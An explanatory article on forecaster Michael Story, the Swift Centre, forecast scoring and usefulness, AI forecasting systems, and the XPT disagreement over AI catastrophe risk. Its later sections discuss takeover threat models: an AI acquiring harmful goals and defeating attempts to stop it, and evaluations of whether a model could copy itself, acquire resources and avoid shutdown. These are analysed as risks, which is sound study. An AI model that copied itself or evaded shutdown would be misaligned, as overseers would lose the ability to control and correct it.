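# Michael Story on superforecasters and AI risk: views and forecasting record

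## Michael Story, the Swift Centre and how forecasters are scored

Michael Story is a forecaster who in 2022 founded the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a London nonprofit that estimates probabilities for organisations with decisions to make. He first became known as a superforecaster. The term refers to people whose measured accuracy put them in the top group of the Good Judgment Project, a research project funded by US intelligence in the 2010s, or of a later tournament that used the same method. He then worked at Good Judgment Inc. before starting the centre. The company grew out of the project and sells forecasts and training, and it describes him in a podcast notice as a superforecaster and managing director.

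Superforecasters matter to the debate about AI because, that same year, those in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave AI catastrophe a much lower probability than AI specialists did. AI catastrophe meant an AI-caused event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The weight the lower estimate deserves depends partly on superforecasters' track record, which came from questions of a particular kind.

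### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for it. IARPA wanted to find out which ways of collecting human judgment gave the best forecasts of world events. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a forecasting tournament, in which people gave probabilities for fixed questions and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. Several research groups entered, each with its own volunteers and methods.

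A usable question had to name an event and a deadline precisely enough for a referee to later answer yes or no. Volunteers gave each question a probability and could revise it as news came in. At the end of each year, Tetlock and Mellers ranked the volunteers by accuracy and put roughly the top 2%, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. If their good year had been luck, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but for the most part it did not.

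Besides selection, Story says, the method included training and support, teamwork, and an algorithm that pools individual forecasts using factors such as how recent they are. He describes it in Telling the Future's *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, a podcast interview from late 2023 whose host also forecasts for the Swift Centre. To test training, the project gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers a short course in probabilistic reasoning. To test teamwork, it compared volunteers who worked alone with others who debated their forecasts in a group. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy.

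The project pooled forecasts by taking a weighted average. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third person's forecast counts double because it is the most recent and they have the best record. The weighted average is (60 + 70 + 2 × 80) / 4, or 72.5%. The project's better algorithms then moved the average further from 50%, on the reasoning that each forecaster has only some of the evidence and would be more confident with all of it. One simple way to do this is to square the odds. A probability of 72.5% is odds of about 2.6 to 1, which squares to about 7 to 1, or 87%.

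*Good Judgment Project*, an archive entry that draws on work by Goldstein and colleagues, compares the project's forecasts with those of US intelligence analysts. The analysts used a prediction market, where contracts pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The project's weighting algorithm beat that market. But the analysts' market had little trading, and when the project's own forecasters used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. The entry's stated confidence in this reading is 85%. If it is right, part of the superforecasters' well-known lead over professional analysts came from the project's averaging method and the lack of trading in the analysts' market, rather than from the forecasters themselves.

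The project's results are also about the near future. Most of its questions closed within a year, many within a few months, and its forecasts on them beat the rival groups' by enough that IARPA dropped the rivals after two years. The project could not have scored forecasts about events decades away, because its funding would have run out before the outcomes were known.

### Brier scores

The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability and o the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is

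(p − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average of this over all the questions. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is what somebody gets for being certain and wrong every time.

A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Somebody who knows nothing about the questions can answer 50% to all of them and score 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by doing the same.

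The squaring is there to reward honesty. If an event really has probability q, a forecaster who says p can expect to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right depends only on the event, so forecasters can't change it. The first term is zero only when p equals q. If an event has a true chance of 20%, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected score of 0.16. An overconfident forecast of 0% raises it to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

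Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". On a yes-or-no question, this gives double the score of counting "yes" alone, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. Anyone comparing two published scores, including the Swift Centre's for 2025, has to know which version each uses and what the questions were. A score of 0.10 is poor for near-certainties but very good for close elections, so it is fair to compare only forecasters who answered the same questions.

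The Brier score also does a poor job of separating forecasters on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1% and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025, a gap that nearly disappears in an average over a few hundred questions. Yet the second forecaster thinks the event is five times as likely, which could easily change what a government should do about it. A good Brier score on ordinary political questions is therefore little direct evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, and much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe is about probabilities of that size.

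### Calibration, resolution and conditional forecasts

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to a hundred different events, about twenty of them should come true. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the events on a list of questions happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% for half the questions and 20% for the rest, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, and the forecasts show the client which events are more likely.

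When forecasting Russia, Story corrected for other forecasters' poor calibration. If they estimated the chance that Russia would take some aggressive step, he raised their figure by 10%. He thought their analysis was basically sound but consistently underestimated Russian assertiveness, so he saved time by keeping the analysis and correcting the bias. He recalled to Telling the Future, without giving a score, that this had worked out pretty well, and said the advantage has since gone because everybody now sees Russia more or less as he did.

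A question resolves when it gets a definite answer and the organisers can score it. Its exact wording can make a large difference to the score. For example, the answer to "Will the United Kingdom hold a general election before 1 July 2024?" is no, because the election took place on 4 July. A forecaster who had expected an early summer election and said 90% would score 0.81, a terrible result for someone who was nearly right. Such accidents tend to even out over many questions. A question about the year 2100 has a different problem, because most of the people who answer it today will be dead before it resolves.

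A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another event or decision comes first. For example, a health ministry considering a ban on exports of a medicine could ask how likely a shortage at home is with the ban and without it. If forecasters answer 30% and 10%, only one of those forecasts can be scored, because the ministry either imposes the ban or does not, and the organisers have to void the other. The 20-point gap also does not mean that the ban causes shortages. Ministries tend to ban exports when supplies already look low, so shortages could follow bans more often even if the bans helped. An official who read the gap as the effect of the ban might reject a policy that works.

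Conditional policy forecasts are the type of forecast closest to a real decision, and practitioners do not think they have mastered them. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, listed fitting these forecasts to what decision makers need among the field's remaining problems. He or she did so in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively.

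### The Swift Centre

The same chief executive describes Tetlock's work as largely academic, a proof of concept, and says serious attempts to make forecasts useful to decision makers have mostly begun in the last few years. The Swift Centre is one of these attempts. It grew out of a January 2022 Twitter post in which Story said it was surprisingly hard to find examples of a forecast changing anyone's course of action. His remedy was to start with the client. He told Telling the Future that "you need to hug very close to decision makers" and learn what options they have before choosing what to forecast.

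Story also wanted people to pay for the forecasts. He thinks forecasters are wasting their time, however accurate they are, if a forecast costs more to produce than the client gains from it. This makes low cost a separate goal, which it had not been for a government-sponsored research project.

The centre's first work looked more like publishing than consulting. *Mantic Monday 7/11/22* (2022), part of a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted two reports from the centre, one on monkeypox and one on Ukraine. It also quoted the centre's description of its panel as a mix of Good Judgment Project superforecasters and people from the financial industry. In November 2023 the centre published forecasts on the war between Israel and Hamas and warned that Israel's conflict with Hezbollah could easily intensify.

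The panel, or at least its description, has since widened. London Tech Week's exhibitor listing, *Swift Centre*, mentions former diplomats, military veterans, AI researchers and winners of *The Economist*'s annual forecasting contest. It advertises help with geopolitical risk, the course of AI and other technology, and changes in public policy. The listing is sales copy and doesn't give the size of the team or the share of superforecasters in it. Swift Centre forecasts therefore don't come only from superforecasters, so the Good Judgment Project's results do not automatically apply to them.

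James Newport, the centre's executive director, described its clients in more detail in another comment under the 2026 post. He said the centre had worked with frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and was advising a UK minister's team on a central piece of its policy. Newport was also about to start a secondment advising what he called one of the country's most influential decision-making committees. He said he could not give details of the work with the labs, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the advice was good.

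Newport was writing to correct a claim in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which had listed the Swift Centre among the organisations that received "millions of dollars" for forecasting research and teaching. He said the centre had not received millions and earned most of its money from direct projects with organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. The post's writer explained that the figure came from totals in the spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and promised a correction, but the sentence was still there in October 2026.

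The grant and contract recorded on Open Philanthropy's own pages total $315,200, far short of millions. *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* records a recommended grant of $200,000 for a series of workshops for UK policymakers and a public report on their content. *Swift Centre Alternative Protein Forecasting* records a $115,200 contract for forecasts about substitutes for animal products. This is an experimental type of contract that Open Philanthropy vets less than its others.

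The larger figure comes from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), which listed $2 million for the launch of the Swift Centre among the largest grants by the Future Fund's regrantors. The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Regrantors were outsiders to whom the fund gave their own budgets, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The $2 million was to cover a director's salary and a team of expert forecasters. The team would forecast trends from the charts of Our World in Data, a statistics website, and topics that bear on humanity's long-term future. It would concentrate on explaining the reasons behind its estimates.

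Astral Codex Ten repeated the sum in July 2022. *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, an EA Forum wiki entry last edited on 13 July 2022, lists the money as already received and cites only the Future Fund's update. So the reports all go back to one announcement by the funder. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

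How much of the $2 million reached the centre is therefore in dispute. The fund may have paid only part of the grant before FTX collapsed, which would fit both the announcement and Newport's denial, but that is a guess. Newport is in a position to know the accounts, but he also has some interest in presenting the centre as a business funded by its clients. In his comment, he doesn't give a figure for what the Future Fund paid.

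## Where Story thinks forecasting fails decision makers

In a January 2022 Twitter thread, Story complained that forecasts rarely changed anyone's plans. He attributed this to most stakeholders in forecasting being more interested in comparing forecasters or methods than in reading forecasts they could act on.

Story nearly always advises organisations against running their own prediction markets or forecasting tournaments, and late that year he explained why in the Substack essay *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. The essay is undated, but a reader was discussing it on Twitter by 7 December 2022.

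In a paper on intelligence agencies, other forecasters blamed the limited use of these methods on bureaucratic politics, leaders' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the methods are. Story accepts that all three happen but thinks forecasters stress these reasons because doing so suits them. Many of the leaders he tries to talk out of running a forecasting tournament are enthusiastic about the idea. In his 2023 interview with Telling the Future, he added that some institutions had tried forecasting and then dropped it. They can't have been hostile to probabilities from the start, so he concludes that the forecasts weren't worth the expense.

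### The case against internal tournaments and markets

Story's main complaint is that tournaments accurately answer questions the organisation cares less about. His example is a question on whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. A referee can settle that question from news reports. But an official wants to know "How worried should we be about North Korea?", or what to do about it, and no referee could score an answer to either.

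The two kinds of question overlap only a little. If the forecast for the missile test rises from 40% to 70%, the official still doesn't know whether the launch would be a routine trial or a sign that the regime was preparing for war. The forecast also wouldn't change if North Korea started selling warheads abroad. Story says the organisers can't simply switch to the better question, because a tournament is a game and its players want a fair contest with clear rules.

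Tournaments are also bad at warning of problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Story told Telling the Future that decision makers rarely have a list of worries to assign probabilities to. More often they have a vague concern about some country, and a really valuable forecast would alert them to a risk they had missed.

Public betting markets have the same weakness, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). Its writer, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, counted 2,821 markets on wars, bank failures and similar risks on Kalshi and Polymarket. Journalists cited these markets to follow events already in the news, but the writer had seen no news story that began with a market. A topic has to be big news before it attracts enough traders to give a useful price.

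Even a well-chosen question can fail if few people trade on it. Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 in 2021, which averaged only $8,000 in trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, and they did. Markets have done better on risks that everyone was already watching. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while traders put the chance of strikes that week at 58% when American bombers were already on their way.

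Story also argues that tournaments mostly produce information about their participants, such as who is well calibrated and who works better in a team. He calls the Good Judgment Project "a study of people" and says he has never heard anyone cite its forecasts except in anecdotes about the forecasters.

The price of all this is usually at least six figures. An organisation needs software, someone to keep players interested, prize money and a great deal of staff time for writing questions. To see what a forecast has to achieve to repay that, suppose a company can spend $100,000 on a backup supplier to avoid a $1 million loss if its main supplier fails. The backup is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 10%. A forecast that moves the company's estimate from 30% to 40% is worth nothing, however accurate it is, because the company buys the backup either way. If the forecast moves the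 estimate from 12% to 4%, the company skips the backup and comes out ahead on average by

$100,000 − 0.04 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

A $100,000 tournament would have to improve two decisions of that size before it paid for itself.

The last problem is finding participants, because most people don't enjoy forecasting, Story says, and the forecasting websites largely share the same users. A company with 100,000 employees can manage with the hundred keenest, but a small one may have hardly any. Employees will bet for fun, he told Telling the Future, but markets on a pending deal or the next quarter's results are "just dead". He didn't blame the law, because prediction markets are legal in the UK, yet the unusual ones on Betfair, a large British betting exchange, attract very little money.

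Story underestimated the demand for betting on events. By 2026 people were trading billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket. But he was largely right about what they would bet on. Sport made up about 90% of Kalshi's trading, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's. Only 6,797 of the roughly 194,000 markets Asterisk examined seemed potentially useful to anyone but the bettors.

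### The uses Story accepts

Story makes an exception for subjects on which people have reason to lie or are too emotional to judge well. During a disease outbreak, for example, officials protect themselves from blame, and politics limits what anyone can safely say. Penalizing people for being wrong deters some bluffers immediately and, over time, reveals who is sincerely mistaken. He thinks such a penalty can be worth having even if the forecasting questions differ slightly from what people need to know.

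He also recommends tournaments for finding talented forecasters to consult later. He recalls that during the pandemic, UK politicians were telling journalists that the health minister was deluded to expect a vaccine soon, while Jonny Kitson, a superforecaster and friend of Story's, was telling people that one was coming and that they should plan for it. Story says forecasters were also ahead of official advice on masks and airborne transmission. They mostly shared these views on Twitter, in private briefings and in group chats rather than on the platforms that scored their forecasts.

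Story compares forecasting tournaments to the ancient Olympics. Beating the best wrestlers in Athens was good evidence that a man would be useful in battle, but he would have been foolish to put down his sword and wrestle if the Spartans attacked. In the same way, an organisation can use a tournament to pick its forecasters without making them keep answering tournament questions afterwards.

The pandemic examples are weaker evidence than a tournament score, though. Story chose them afterwards, from among his friends, and doesn't list the advice that turned out wrong. Nobody scored the group chats, so nobody knows how much better their advice was than that of other well-informed people.

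### Story's remedy

In the essay, Story says the Swift Centre starts with one large topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine or what would follow if it did. The forecasters then choose the smaller questions themselves, give probabilities and write comments explaining their thinking. They concentrate on conditional questions close to the decision maker's choices. The client gets a briefing with probabilities that can be scored and comments that explain how they fit together. Story admits that he is "talking my own book", since his centre offers this service.

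For North Korea, a panel might ask how likely a nuclear test is this year, and how that would change if the United States cancelled a military exercise. Those two answers would be more useful to an official than the missile forecast. The official would also learn why the panel thinks the exercise matters, and could notice if the panel had overlooked something.

Story's best support for adding explanations comes from Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser in the first months of the pandemic. In an interview quoted by Jared Peterson, a researcher who trains people in high-stakes decision-making, Story says Cummings found that some of the most useful material he received and circulated in government was "not forecasting" but explanations of what was going on. People can work out what might stop a virus if they know how it spreads, but not from a forecast of next month's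 cases. Story is reporting Cummings's view secondhand, but Cummings had to use the material.

The centre's published work has not always included those explanations. A 2024 Google DeepMind paper on dangerous AI capabilities included forecasts by the centre. FutureSearch called these forecasts "provocative but shallow" in a 2024 post, *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, because the paper listed a few points of disagreement without giving any complete argument. FutureSearch also noted that the centre gives its clients justifications privately, so DeepMind may have seen much more than the public did.

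One reader replied to the post that written reasoning is expensive and that people happily use weather forecasts without it. That works for weather because forecasters have a long record on the same kind of question. The Swift Centre's clients mostly face situations with no such record, so they need the reasoning more. But every hour the panel spends writing comments raises the cost, which Story wants to keep down.

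It may also matter who chooses the smaller questions. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a LessWrong post by someone who forecasts for decision makers, argues that people act on a model of the world when they have helped to build it. By that standard, a panel that picks the questions and delivers a briefing still gives the client somebody else's view of what matters. Story's advice to stay close to decision makers and learn their options would help, but only if the client has time to take part.

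### What happened when organisations tried forecasting

A year before the essay, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) also advised against internal markets, except for limited uses and for questions about the wider economy. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, who were members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote the report for Upstart, an AI lending company.

Some of their evidence counts against Story's main complaint. At Siemens, an internal market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools suggested it could be on time. Hewlett-Packard's market forecast printer sales better than the company's own process. Managers care about deadlines and sales, and the markets worked with only 20 to 60 traders, who were given starting money by the companies. So an organisation can get accurate answers to important questions if it pays people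 to take part.

Yet most companies gave up their markets after a short time. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when the company stopped collaborating with academics at Caltech, and Google's first market closed after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that markets fail to catch on than about why. They suspect clumsy software, the difficulty of writing informative questions, and the trouble a market causes when it exposes a colleague's bad plan. They also suggest that managers may not notice a modest benefit, so a company might drop a market after the trial even if it made decisions 20% better.

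The founder of Inkling Markets, which began running internal markets in 2006, blames managers. In a comment under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he said that his two companies had worked with more than 150 organisations, and that those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on a forecast would often have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

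This is close to the explanation that Story calls self-serving, and it does come from someone who sold the product. But Story's own explanation, that the questions are irrelevant, doesn't cover every case either, because companies also dropped markets that forecast their deadlines and sales. Managers probably ignore some forecasts because they are irrelevant and others because they matter too much.

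The Forecasting Research Institute claims more success with institutions. Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, replied to the same post that the institute's work had informed national security officials and frontier AI companies' policies on more capable models. He said most of the details were confidential and had been shown mainly to the institute's funders. In one public example, forecasters in the institute's XPT expected AI models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. Rosenberg says this forecast helped prompt Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks.

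That forecast helped to change a funder's plans, which is the kind of example Story could not easily find in 2022. It is less clear that anyone benefited, because Rosenberg gives no evidence of what the new benchmarks achieved. Rosenberg also agrees with much of Story's criticism. He thinks that forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, and that prediction markets discourage people from sharing their reasons.

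The clearest personal examples of useful forecasting involve questions that closely matched a decision. One user replying to the LessWrong question *When has forecasting been useful for you* reported knowing a Ukrainian who moved days before the Russian invasion because of the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The decision to leave depended almost entirely on whether Russia would invade. Another user, who claimed to have been at Metaculus at the time, said it had repeatedly tried and failed to use forecasting for its own internal decisions. Both reports are second-hand or anonymous, but they fit Story's view that the hard part is matching the forecast to the choice.

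### AI forecasting systems

Story's examples come from geopolitics and the pandemic, and he wrote his essay before the AI systems that now compete with superforecasters existed. Applying his argument to those systems goes beyond what he says in the essay, the thread or the interview.

These systems combine a general AI model with software that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten post, describes a trial of FutureSearch's system. The writer asked it how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7%, at a cost of $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

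Such agreement doesn't prove any of them right, since they may all have relied on the same evidence. Contests are a better test. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. The post's writer thought the best systems and the best people were too close to rank. On the current trend the systems would be well ahead within a year, but the writer left open whether the trend would continue or flatten at the level of the best people.

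AI forecasting removes most of Story's objection about cost. In the supplier example, a forecast worth $60,000 would cost about as much as lunch. It also removes the need for human players, who can get bored, so an organisation can ask about a dull merger or a single late delivery.

An organisation could even ask a forecasting system questions that no tournament would accept. The post suggests asking for a forecast of a policy's effect, in whatever sense the user intends, although nobody could grade the answer afterwards. Such questions would be closer to "what should we do about North Korea?", but the systems earned their reputation on questions with clear answers, such as who will win an election. Users would therefore have much less evidence that the answers are reliable.

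Choosing the question remains difficult. In the FutureSearch trial, the writer began with a project to end respiratory infections and had to turn that goal into a question about whether infections would fall by half by 2040. A donor might reasonably fund the project for a much smaller fall, and would then learn little from the 7% forecast. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* makes the same point about investors. People could bet on which company would win the takeover battle for Warner, but a large shareholder such as BlackRock cared more about what the deal would do to its investments.

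AI can help with this part too. FutureSearch's system suggested a follow-up question about a 25% fall by 2035, and anyone can ask a chatbot for the biggest risks in a business plan. The Forecasting Research Institute has a method called conditional trees, in which experts name events that would change their minds about a larger question. Researchers then rank the events by how much learning whether each one happened would be expected to shift the experts' forecasts. People do this work slowly, and AI could do much of it. But the method starts with a larger question that somebody has already chosen, and a list of a thousand possible risks is not a useful warning unless someone can tell which few deserve attention.

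"How worried should we be about AI?" is as hard to score as the question about North Korea. The easy substitute is to ask what a model will score on some benchmark by a certain date. Rosenberg says the XPT showed that people's disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on progress on existing benchmarks. A forecaster could therefore predict every score correctly and do little to resolve the argument about danger.

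Making forecasts cheap also doesn't make people accept unwelcome ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which the writer's own movement was spending heavily to bring about. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The writer decided the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and kept hoping for the treaty.

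## Why superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a low probability

Story does not seem to have said publicly why superforecasters rated AI catastrophe so unlikely. The available explanations come from the XPT's organisers, participants and critics.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts ranged from AI researchers at leading laboratories to think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. For questions too far in the future to score, the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

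The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI rows show forecasts by AI experts, and the other two rows show forecasts by experts in all the fields. The XPT counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the gap was widest for AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. People who thought AI was dangerous also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. So part of the gap may reflect different views of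 how fragile the world is in general.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

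The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had argued their case well. The eleven people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

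For eight weeks, the participants debated on a forum and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

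### Engagement and selection

A popular explanation for the XPT result was that participants engaged too little. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before the tournament and had too little time to absorb them. One participant noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Another wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the original question had been forgotten. A separate comment there gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

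The adversarial collaboration makes this explanation much less likely. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and most sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Afterwards, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, rejected the explanation in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

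But the institute had chosen these sceptics because they doubted the risk. Their median forecast was lower than that of superforecasters in the XPT, even though the new question covered more than extinction. Their resistance to changing their forecasts is therefore weaker evidence about how an ordinary superforecaster would respond to the same 80 hours. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case also left out the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

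Selection could also have raised the experts' estimates. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and to spend months on a tournament about them. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Selection could explain this, but it could also be that the arguments are good and convinced the people who learned them.

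Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy on short-run questions, where the safest answer is often that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone in the habit of giving that answer would do well in the Good Judgment Project but might underrate the chance of a rare upheaval decades away.

Skilled forecasters don't always give AI catastrophe a low probability. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records on short-run questions. The forecasting group Samotsvety, which also has a very good record, has given higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster.

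### Narrow definitions and tiny probabilities

Some people who expect AI to take control of the world don't expect it to kill nearly everyone. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration thought its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he feared. In most of his scenarios, the economy grows enormously under AI control and more than a million people survive. The organisers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but could not find wording precise enough to resolve the question.

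The institute partly tested this explanation by asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The concerned group's median was thus 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times in the final forecasts of existential catastrophe. The narrow wording therefore accounts for a good deal of the larger ratio, but it can't account for a 31-point gap on a question about mass death. The question also doesn't cover a bloodless takeover, on which the groups might be closer or further apart.

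People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a separate survey by the institute, members of the public put the risk of extinction at about 5% when asked in one format, and at about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds with different examples. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected superforecasters to be less susceptible to this because they use probabilities all the time. Even so, the sceptics' first forecasts of existential catastrophe ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a 30-million-fold difference.

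Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. The 0.38% figure is therefore rough, but this uncertainty doesn't obviously favour either side. Experts may have been drawn towards the earlier estimates listed in the tournament's briefing on AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions the use of a single probability. Imagine a die with a star on one face, and three more faces that may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure would hide how much is unknown about the die. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind, so it may be better to report the lower and upper bounds. A forecaster could then accept both 0.38%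 and 3% as possible. Reporting a range would be more candid, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend on the risk.

### Slow progress and long arguments

Another explanation is that superforecasters expected AI to advance slowly. The XPT's organisers asked about this in a survey after the tournament. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.225%, which rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. The survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world to a similar degree.

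The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters', and about six times when both groups assumed the same arrival date. The superforecasters' expectation of slower progress therefore explains part of the disagreement, but most of it remains. Only about twenty experts answered, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

The adversarial collaboration suggests that the sceptics' low probability stemmed from their views about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would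 still require people.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. It gave them a list of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The question was far broader than extinction, so the similar answers don't mean the groups agreed about extinction. They do suggest that many sceptics doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it existed.

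The superforecasters also distrusted arguments with many steps. For AI to destroy humanity, developers must build a system far more capable than people, it must acquire harmful goals, and it must defeat every attempt to stop it. If there were five such steps and each had a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe would be about 3%. At 80% per step, it would be about 33%, so moderate disagreements about each step can produce a tenfold difference in the final estimate.

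The sceptics took their precedent from human history, in which the world usually changes slowly and nothing has killed everyone. The concerned group took theirs from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. If that is the right comparison, extinction is close to the default once AI is much more capable than people, and it is the prediction of survival that needs a long chain of reasoning. Neither comparison is close enough to settle the matter, because humans design AI, whereas those mammals did not design humans, and no earlier technology could make its own plans.

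The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and reduce the participants' disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

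The small effect is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates he or she expects to hold later. If a sceptic at 0.1% has a probability p of rising to at least 1%, then

p × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so p ≤ 10%

However good a question is, sceptics can't coherently expect its answer to persuade them, though it could still surprise them. They said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would do more to change their minds than any theoretical argument.

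### The questions resolved by mid-2025

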